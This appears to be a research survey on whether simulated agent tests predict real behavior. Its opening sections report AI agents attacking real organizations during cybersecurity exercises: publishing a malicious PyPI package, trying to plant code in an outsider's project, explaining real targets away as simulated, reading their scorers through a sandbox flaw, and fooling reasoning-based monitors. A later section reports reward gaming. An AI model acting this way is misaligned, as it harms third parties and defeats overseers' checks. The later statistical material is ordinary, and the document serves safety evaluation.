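A better test would keep the situation fixed and change only the evidence that it is real. Anthropic ran such tests after some of its models attacked real organizations during simulated exercises.

### Tests with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In three cases, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. The models had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

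| Model | What happened | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognized that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it | Mostly as parts of a simulated internet |
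| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its practice target shut down | As parts of a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, it withdrew the strong version of this claim because it relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The exercises in all four incidents came from the same partner. METR, an independent evaluation organization, is due to investigate them.

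### What the agents believed

Opus 4.7 is the simplest case because it recognized that the company was real. The name matched and the exercise's network could reach the company, so Opus 4.7 assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 continued much less often. A more convincing simulation wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it had permission to attack.

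Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the registry were real. It then decided that the registry was simulated, partly because the date on the machines was 2026, which was the actual year. Several of Anthropic's tests suggest that this wasn't a fair reading of the evidence:

- Anthropic showed each tool reply from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the replies as likely to come from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly identified the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.
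- Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions could affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they could. By the time it published, almost none did.
- At one decision point, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said so from about 11% to 88%. It still took steps outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs.

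The last result comes from the kind of test that the realism experiments lacked. The situation stayed the same while Mythos 5's statements about whether it was real changed a great deal, yet its conduct barely changed. Counting how often an agent mentions a simulation would therefore have been a poor way to predict what it would do.

Mythos 5 did respond to unmistakable evidence that the environment was real. When a tool reply included an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

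Mythos 5 most plausibly settled on a convenient assumption early and then interpreted new evidence to fit it. The evidence does not show that it knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and only weak hints of unstated doubt in the model's internal activity.

The internal research model investigated the question more thoroughly, spending a long time testing whether the internet was real. It still reached the wrong conclusion, and did so again in 75% of reruns. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic reran the end of the transcript, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. For this model, the conclusion about whether the environment was real did affect behavior. It always stopped when researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment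 was real, and never stopped when they started it with a statement that the environment was simulated.

The agent also behaved much better when Anthropic told it that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. It then always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

### Rebuilding the incidents in simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. During one of its cybersecurity exercises, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the situation with simulated tools and no internet access.

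Each test started just before the attack, from the summary of earlier work that an agent relies on when its context fills up. Up to 16 clarifications were added to this summary, such as that the maintainer was outside the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it went ahead with the attack in every run, even with all 16. Adding an explicit order not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

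Of the six other models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not in the rest.

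Mythos 5 also repeated poor arguments. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be fake because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found in the models' answers concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than any other model.

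The researchers generated 100 other exercises with Petri to test whether the behavior was specific to this incident. The table shows how often each agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool replies were fabricated.

| Agent | Tried to attack an outsider | Stated that tool replies were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
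| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Mythos 5 rarely stated that its tool replies were fake, so simulation awareness does not easily explain its 60%. GPT-6 Astra's 32% might be lower in a real environment, because Astra nearly always recognized the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the main results of the rebuilt incident for this reason.

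The low rates at the bottom of the table have the opposite problem and may be too low. The newer Claude models considered that they might be in a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Their better results could come from better conduct or from recognizing the test, and the experiment can't separate the two. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low because the model ran out of context before the end of most runs.

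In Anthropic's own simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's exercises, those two newer models tried to attack outsiders in 1% of runs or fewer. The scenarios and definitions differ, so neither figure is an estimate of how often these models would do this in real use. Mythos 5 behaved worst in both sets of tests. In Anthropic's version, the two newer models caused harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

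The other reconstruction concerns a test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) divided the incident into four behaviors, built a small scripted environment for each, and ran publicly available models 64 times in each environment.

| Behavior in the incident | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
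| Writing files to shared infrastructure without permission | Easy to reproduce, though GLM 5.2 left files in only 7 of 64 runs |
| Asking other agents for help | Rare |
| Sharing ways around restrictions with other agents | Varied greatly between models |
| Using them to reach outside systems | Very common |

Requests for help became much more frequent when the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying the model had been trained to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI's agents may have had such training, so the low rate without that sentence could reflect a difference between the models rather than a flaw in the environment. The study also tested each behavior separately, with scripted messages in place of other agents. It therefore shows that the individual behaviors can recur, but not how often they would combine into a whole incident.

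Slocum and colleagues report that the agents were highly aware that the tasks were tests or otherwise artificial. The agents most often guessed that they were being tested on honesty, specifically on whether they would make up an answer to an impossible task. Some avoided making up data but tried to break into systems they had no permission to use, which was the behavior the test actually measured.

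Some agents also found a weakness in the sandbox, read the code that scored them, and changed their behavior to match what they thought it rewarded. The researchers excluded those runs. But awareness of being tested doesn't by itself make the reconstruction unrealistic, because in the real incident OpenAI's agents also recognized that they were working on a well-known public test.

### What keeps a synthetic test safe

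Synthetic tools are supposed to be safe because an agent's mistakes can't affect anyone. In Anthropic's incidents, the agents were told they were in such an environment, but their actions could affect real systems. Describing the environment as simulated may have made things worse, because the agents could use that description to explain away any sign that their targets were real. The protection has to come from the network, which should block access to outside systems whether or not the agent thinks they are real.

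Instructions can still reduce the risk. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks that specifying them would probably have prevented the attacks. The experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that an early instruction may not be enough when a run is long. Monitoring can also help, but not if it relies on the agent's account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

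If a simulation looks exactly like a real service, an agent can't tell which one it is using, so its conduct shouldn't depend on whether it thinks the service is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the agent stated that nothing was real. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. An agent that skips the manager's approval because it thinks the shop is fake could do the same in a real shop that it mistakes for a test.

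## Paired tests of whether simulated results hold in deployment

The most direct way to test whether a simulated result holds is to run the same scenario in simulation and with real tools, then compare the verdicts. Very few researchers have done this with AI agents. The closest studies concern smart lights, a bank's support chat and ChatGPT.

### Four outcomes of a paired run

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 refund requests in a simulated shop, then the same 100 requests in the real shop, starting from the same orders. Each request has one of four outcomes:

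| | Passes in the real shop | Fails in the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 90 | 2 |
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 2 |

Three measures summarize the table:

- Verdict fidelity is the share of requests with the same verdict in both shops, here (90 + 2) / 100 = 92%.
- The false clearance rate is P(real fail | simulated pass), here 2/92 = 2.2%.
- The false alarm rate is P(real pass | simulated fail), here 6/8 = 75%.

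*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines verdict fidelity and false clearance. The false alarm rate is the counterpart of false clearance for simulated failures.

A developer who investigated the eight simulated failures would find that six of them don't happen in the real shop, even though fidelity is 92%. Fidelity is high mainly because the agent passes 90 of the requests in both shops. A useless simulator that passed every request would have an even higher fidelity, 96%. Its false clearance rate would be 4%, the same as the agent's failure rate in the real shop. A false clearance rate is therefore only impressive if it is well below the real failure rate.

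With a weak agent, fidelity can be high even when the false clearance rate is also high. If 95 of 100 requests fail in both the simulated and real shops, and four of the five that pass in the simulated shop fail in the real one, fidelity is 96% and the false clearance rate is 80%.

Comparing overall scores hides even more of the disagreement, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the table, the agent passes 92% of requests in simulation and 96% in the real shop. The gap is only four points, although the simulated and real verdicts differ on eight requests.

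The denominator of an error rate also matters. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* recommends reporting the share of accepted runs that an independent check rejects, and distinguishes this from the usual false-positive rate, which divides by all real failures. In the refund example, two cases pass in simulation but fail in the real shop. They are 2.2% of simulated passes, so a simulated pass is mostly trustworthy, but the simulation still misses half of all real failures.

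Even a perfect simulation can produce mismatches by chance. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing a request in either shop, two independent runs agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and 20% of simulated passes fail in the real shop. A tester can measure this variation by repeating the real runs, or remove it by replaying a fixed list of actions in both settings.

### 240 simulated passes in a real home

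Zhan and colleagues used fixed actions for their main tests. They compared SimuHome, a simulator for testing smart-home agents, with a real home whose lights ran on Home Assistant, a home-automation program. A typical test had four steps:

1. A script sends the same command, such as `turn_off`, in the simulator and in the home.
2. After a set delay, which can be as short as 0.05 seconds, a check reads the state of the light.
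3. In the home, a camera also records how bright the lamp is.
4. The same rule decides in both settings whether the command succeeded.

The camera provides an independent check on the lamp, because Home Assistant may report that a lamp is off while it is still lit. Before each session, the camera had to show clearly different brightness with the lamp on and off. In sessions with several lamps, it also had to distinguish them from each other. The researchers discarded two early sessions, one at dusk because the camera couldn't separate the lamps well enough, and one at midday because on and off looked too similar. If evidence was missing, they recorded no verdict instead of assuming agreement.

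The simulator passed all 240 trials in the main set. The results in the home depended on what the researchers checked:

| Property | Failures in the home | False clearance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported completion of the command | 240 of 240 | 100% |
| State reported by the software after the set delay | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
| State visible to the camera after the set delay | 42 of 240 | 17.5% |
| State once the light had settled | 0 of 240 | 0% |

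The camera showed failures only when a command turned a light off and the delay was 0.25 seconds or less. The software's reports were wrong only at the shortest delays. Completion probably failed every time because the check came too early. In a later test with a live agent, the command returned before the software had updated the light's state.

Because every simulated run passed, this set can't be used to measure false alarms. Verdict fidelity here is 100% minus the false clearance rate, so it ranges from 0% to 100% for the same 240 runs. Even if all the trials were independent, the zero failures in 240 in the last row would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The trials used two devices in one home, so they provide little evidence about other homes.

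### The property and the moment of reading

The results are compatible if a device's settled state and the status reported right after a command count as separate measures of success. Someone who wants the lamp off before going to sleep cares about its settled state, which the simulator got right every time. An agent that turns off a heater and immediately reads its status to choose the next step depends on what the software reports then. Timing can change scores even within a simulator. In SimuHome's own tests, waiting three seconds before scoring raised one agent's success rate at changing lights from 44% to 62%.

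Some errors in the home lasted much longer than a fraction of a second. When someone switched on a television without using Home Assistant, the software kept reporting the old state for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest measurements. A door sensor recorded 85 changes instead of 40 when the door opened and closed 20 times. An agent that acts on every recorded change would act about twice as often as it should.

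Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the audit at two other sites, with 120 trials in an office and 80 in a second home. They found no false clearances in completion, reported state or settled state, because the software at both sites waited for a lamp to confirm a change before reporting it. The cameras there couldn't reliably time events within a second, so the researchers couldn't repeat the test that had produced the 42 failures. A false clearance rate therefore applies to a particular deployment, property and moment, not to the simulator in general.

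A pass or fail from the simulator didn't show which commands were risky, but earlier failures did. The researchers grouped trials by property, whether the light turned on or off, and type of setup. If *k* of *n* simulated passes in a group had failed in the home, they estimated the risk as (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1). They then used these estimates, unchanged, to predict failures in a new setup, where a door sensor triggered a lamp. In this test, the simulated passes came from Home Assistant with virtual devices instead of SimuHome.

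The table gives the Brier scores of four methods. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), so lower is better.

| Method | First 3 sessions | Next 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| One rate for each type of setup and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Rates that also depend on the property and on or off | 0.111 | 0.088 |
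| Lookup of each device's usual delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |

Trusting every pass was the worst method both times. The more detailed rates did best in the first three sessions, when daylight varied. In the next eight, the researchers controlled the light with curtains, and remembering how each device behaved worked better. Six of those eight sessions produced identical results in all 12 trials, so they provide less evidence than six independent sessions would.

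### Two simulators with the same blind spot

Zhan and colleagues also compared the results for 160 of the trials with verdicts from a second simulator, S5-HES. S5-HES agreed with SimuHome every time both gave a verdict, including when the command had failed in the home. Requiring a command to pass in both simulators would therefore not have caught any of the failures.

The false clearance rates give the opposite impression. For reported state, the rate was 20 of 160 (12.5%) with SimuHome but 0 of 120 with S5-HES. S5-HES advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it can't give a verdict at a delay of 0.05 seconds. This excluded 40 trials, including all 20 failures. Reports of a false clearance rate therefore need to include the number of cases in which the simulator gave no verdict.

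*OccuBench* had no real environment to check its simulators against. The real-home measurements discussed here show that two simulators can agree perfectly with each other and still make the same errors.

### When an agent chooses the actions

Live agents make pairing harder because they may not take the intended action. One agent that planned before acting carried out all 32 test scenarios as specified. All 32 passed in the simulator, but the camera showed 12 failures at the chosen delays and none once the lights had settled. This is consistent with the results from fixed actions.

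Another agent, which chose one step at a time, took the specified action in 23 of 32 scenarios, a different action in six, and no action in three. If an agent refunds the lamp in simulation but the kettle in the real shop, the different verdicts don't show whether the simulated tool was accurate. In separate tests, every action matched the specified one after the step-by-step agent was switched to another model and provider, so the whole software setup can affect whether a paired test is possible.

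### From smart lights to software tools

Software tools also have a delay between accepting a request and completing it. Suppose `refund_item` returns "refunded" as soon as a payment company accepts the request, but the order record updates three seconds later. A scripted shop usually updates the record immediately. An agent that calls `get_order` right after the refund would pass in the scripted shop, but in the real one it would find the lamp still listed as not refunded and might refund the customer twice. The payment company's ledger or a bank statement would serve the same purpose as the camera, because neither depends on what the tool returned to the agent.

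The 17.5% rate doesn't carry over to software agents because it depends on how quickly these lamps dimmed and which delays the researchers chose. A language model usually takes longer than 0.25 seconds to produce its next call, so most of these visible failures would be over before an agent could act on them. Software delays can last from milliseconds to days, and some software failures, such as a double payment, don't correct themselves. The smart-home study is good evidence that the same simulated pass can be right about one property and wrong about another, but it doesn't estimate how often software agents fail after passing a simulation.

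### Four versions of a bank's support agent

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Brazilian bank Nubank, is closer to ordinary tool use. It compared real and simulated conversations for four deployed versions of an agent that helps customers with card deliveries. The versions used different OpenAI models, instructions and tools. One, for example, gained the ability to update a delivery address.

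The simulator, Snowglobe, uses language models to play customers and answer tool calls. The researchers configured it with one set of real conversations and kept another set for testing, with 1,000 conversations per version. They then generated 250 simulated conversations for each version. GPT-4.1 Mini judged every conversation on five pass-or-fail criteria:

- whether the agent mishandled a request to reissue a card
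- whether it verified the customer's input
- whether it checked the delivery data
- whether its responses were concise
- whether it resolved the issue concisely

The table gives the average failure rate across the five criteria, with 95% intervals. The last column gives results from a simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played both the customer and the tools without Snowglobe's planning.

| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
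|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% ± 0.8 | 33.1% ± 2.2 | 45.3% ± 1.5 |
| 2 | 43.7% ± 1.1 | 55.6% ± 1.6 | 43.2% ± 2.0 |
| 3 | 36.3% ± 1.0 | 33.8% ± 1.9 | 37.9% ± 2.0 |
| 4 | 29.7% ± 0.9 | 30.3% ± 1.8 | 45.7% ± 2.0 |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst, but reversed the other two. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the real ones, and the rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.67 (1 would mean identical order). The simpler simulator, also based on a language model, had a correlation of −0.09 and ranked the best version last, so the choice of simulator can lead a company to opposite decisions about the same agent.

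Four versions are too few to establish how well Snowglobe ranks agents. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, and four of those match the real order exactly or with one neighboring pair swapped. A random ranking would therefore do at least as well as Snowglobe one time in six. Alcobaça and colleagues give intervals for the scores but not for the correlation, for which a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.77 to 0.99. More conversations would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from the number of versions.

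Snowglobe's scores were off by 0.6 to 11.9 percentage points. The largest error, for version 2, was almost as large as the 14-point gap between the best and worst versions with real customers. Snowglobe also gave versions 1 and 3 almost the same score, although version 3 was clearly better in real use. It could help a company spot a large drop in performance, but not choose between similar versions.

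The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. Experts who read a mix of conversations from version 4 correctly identified 42 of 50 real ones and 35 of 50 simulated ones. Researchers found something similar when people replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench.

The study compares versions across the two settings, but it didn't run any customer's request in both from the same starting state, so the four outcomes can't be counted. The researchers also didn't test whether Snowglobe's tool replies matched those of the bank's systems. Snowglobe keeps no database of the bank's state, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test delays, stored state or side effects. An agent that reissued the same card twice after a timeout could do well on all of Snowglobe's tests. Two of the paper's 16 authors work for Guardrails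 AI, which makes Snowglobe, so an independent test would be valuable.

### What the live tests add

Nubank also used simulation to choose changes, then tested two of them by giving some real customers the new system and others the old one. The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a human. Satisfaction is the share of survey respondents who would recommend the service minus the share who would not.

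| Change | Self-service rate, in points | Satisfaction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| New Card Management agent instead of the Card Delivery agent | +4.90 (4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 (32.81 to 40.57) |
| Qwen3.5 instead of the existing model | +8.82 (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 (−3.97 to 1.55) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The live improvements are large and well measured, but they are weaker evidence that the simulator predicts real performance.

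The simulation and the live test of the Card Management agent used different baselines. In simulation, the final version made unnecessary transfers to human staff in 16.0% of conversations, down from 22.4% for the first version. The live test compared the final version with the older Card Delivery agent, which supported a narrower range of requests. Some of the improvement in the live test may therefore have come from the new features, and the first version might also have outperformed the older agent.

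The live test of Qwen3.5 is more comparable to its simulation, because both compared Qwen3.5 with the existing model. The researchers had screened 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations. Qwen3.5 did better at completing conversations but failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of cases, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The researchers revised Qwen3.5's instructions before the live test, so customers used a different version from the one that received those scores.

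Both changes that went live raised the self-service rate, but two successes are weak evidence of how often a simulated improvement would fail in real use. Even if half of all such improvements failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that both succeeded. The company also didn't deploy the versions that did badly in simulation, so it can't know how many would have worked well.

### Forecasting misbehavior from real conversations

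OpenAI tested its forecasts on a much larger scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They counted how often those responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they applied the same checks to its real conversations.

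Across 60 combinations of misbehavior and model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For prohibited content, they were correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts.

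The correlation may be high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are consistently much rarer than others. A better test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and was no more accurate on average. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the forecast in 8 of 11 such categories.

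The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from actual use had to come from the test environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. One likely source was tools whose replies depend on stored state.

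This is useful evidence about simulated tools because it separates errors in the tools and other software from changes in what users ask. But the forecasts cover one response at a time, so they don't show whether an agent that makes 20 calls would finish its task or recover after a failed payment.

### How few paired studies exist

The table shows how close the available studies come to a paired test of an agent with software tools:

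| Study | Same cases in both settings | Agents' results compared | Live software tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castellani and colleagues | Yes, single calls | No, only tool replies | No, coded tools |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, recorded calls | No, only tool replies | Yes, Lark |
| *C-World* | Yes, 50 tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Alcobaça and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
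| Zhan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, smart-home devices |

Only *C-World* meets all three conditions, and its main result is that the two rankings of models were similar. No published study appears to report all four outcomes for an agent using both simulated and live versions of the same software tools. Replacing τ-bench's simulated customers with people left the tools scripted. Reconstructions of security incidents compare many simulated runs with a single real event.

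Zhan and colleagues mention one study, ToolEmu, which used a language model to simulate tools and tested whether the failures it found could plausibly happen in reality. But a plausible failure may still not happen with the real tool. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that paired tests are also rare for agents that write programs for robots.

Real runs are costly and risky, and paired tests are also hard to set up. The tester has to create the same starting state in the simulated and real environments, then find a record of the outcome that doesn't rely on the tool's own reply.

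### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Because real runs are expensive, a tester might have only 50 of them but thousands of simulated ones. Statisticians have a method for combining the two, called prediction-powered inference. The tester runs *n* tasks in both settings and *N* further tasks in simulation only. The estimate of the agent's real pass rate is

average of the *N* simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over the *n* pairs.

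Suppose an agent passes 75% of 2,000 simulated refund tasks. On 50 paired tasks, it passes 37 in simulation and 29 in the real shop. The average difference is (29 − 37) / 50 = −0.16, so the estimated real pass rate is 0.75 − 0.16 = 0.59, or 59%. The correction removes the simulator's average error even if nobody knows its cause.

Whether the estimate is more precise than the real runs alone depends on how well the two results match on individual tasks. Take an agent with a 60% pass rate in both settings, 50 pairs and 2,000 further simulated runs. A single pass-or-fail result has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If ρ is the correlation between paired results, the standard error of the combined estimate is

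√(0.24 × 2(1 − ρ) / 50 + 0.24 / 2,000).

The 50 real runs alone have a standard error of √(0.24 / 50) = 0.069. At a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.045, so the simulated runs help. At a correlation of 0.3, its standard error is 0.083, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulation. The simulated runs reduce the standard error only when the correlation is above about 0.51.

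With a 60% pass rate in both settings, a correlation of 0.8 means that about 5 of the 50 pairs have different verdicts, the false clearance rate is 8% and the false alarm rate is 12%. At a correlation of 0.3, about 17 pairs differ, and the rates are 28% and 42%. The simulated pass rate equals the real one in both cases, so a tester who compares only the pass rates cannot tell the two cases apart.

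### Giving the simulation less weight

The loss at low correlations occurs because the correction includes random variation from the simulated half of each pair. A tester can reduce it by giving the simulation a weight λ:

estimate = average of the *n* real results + λ × (average of the *N* simulated results − average of the *n* paired simulated results).

The estimate is the original one when λ = 1 and uses only the real runs when λ = 0. If simulated and real results have equal variance, the best λ is ρ / (1 + *n*/*N*).

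| Correlation | Best weight | Standard error, full weight | Standard error, best weight | Real runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 55 |

With the best weight, the simulated runs no longer make the estimate worse. But at a correlation of 0.3, 2,000 of them improve it only about as much as five extra real runs would. Generating more would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave the standard error at 0.066. A tester would gain more by running more pairs or improving the simulator.

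In practice, the tester has to estimate the best weight from the same 50 pairs, which makes the result look slightly more precise than it is. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about control variates, a related method. In their tests, control variate intervals could contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level implies. Their own method, SureSim, doesn't use this weight, but its intervals remain valid with small samples.

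They tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. Each test used 60 paired trials, plus up to 700 further simulated ones for one controller and over 2,100 for the other. The results follow the pattern in the refund example:

| Robot test | Correlation between real and simulated results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained to put a tomato on a plate, tested on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
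| General-purpose controller, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Same controller, three starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

The only planned difference between the last two tests was that the final one left out a starting position that was hard in both simulation and the real world. Without it, the simulator could no longer predict which real trials would go badly. A simulator may therefore look informative only because the test mixes easy and hard tasks, and stop being useful when the tasks are similarly difficult.

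Badithela and colleagues also made the paired results match more closely. They used the same random seed in both settings, and for each real starting position they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions. A tester of software agents could similarly average several simulated runs of each paired task, which takes few resources and reduces the effect of chance.

The method only works if the paired tasks are a random sample of the tasks the tester cares about. The robot study only approximated this, because the additional simulated objects came from digital libraries and had no physical copies in the lab. With software tools, the pairs are likely to include too many lookups, which are safer to run live than refunds. If all 50 pairs are calls to `get_order`, the correction accounts for how simulated lookups differ from real ones, but an estimate for refunds would still rely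 on the simulator. Fifty pairs can also miss rare problems. If the real shop causes an extra failure in 1% of runs, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 50 real runs will include one.
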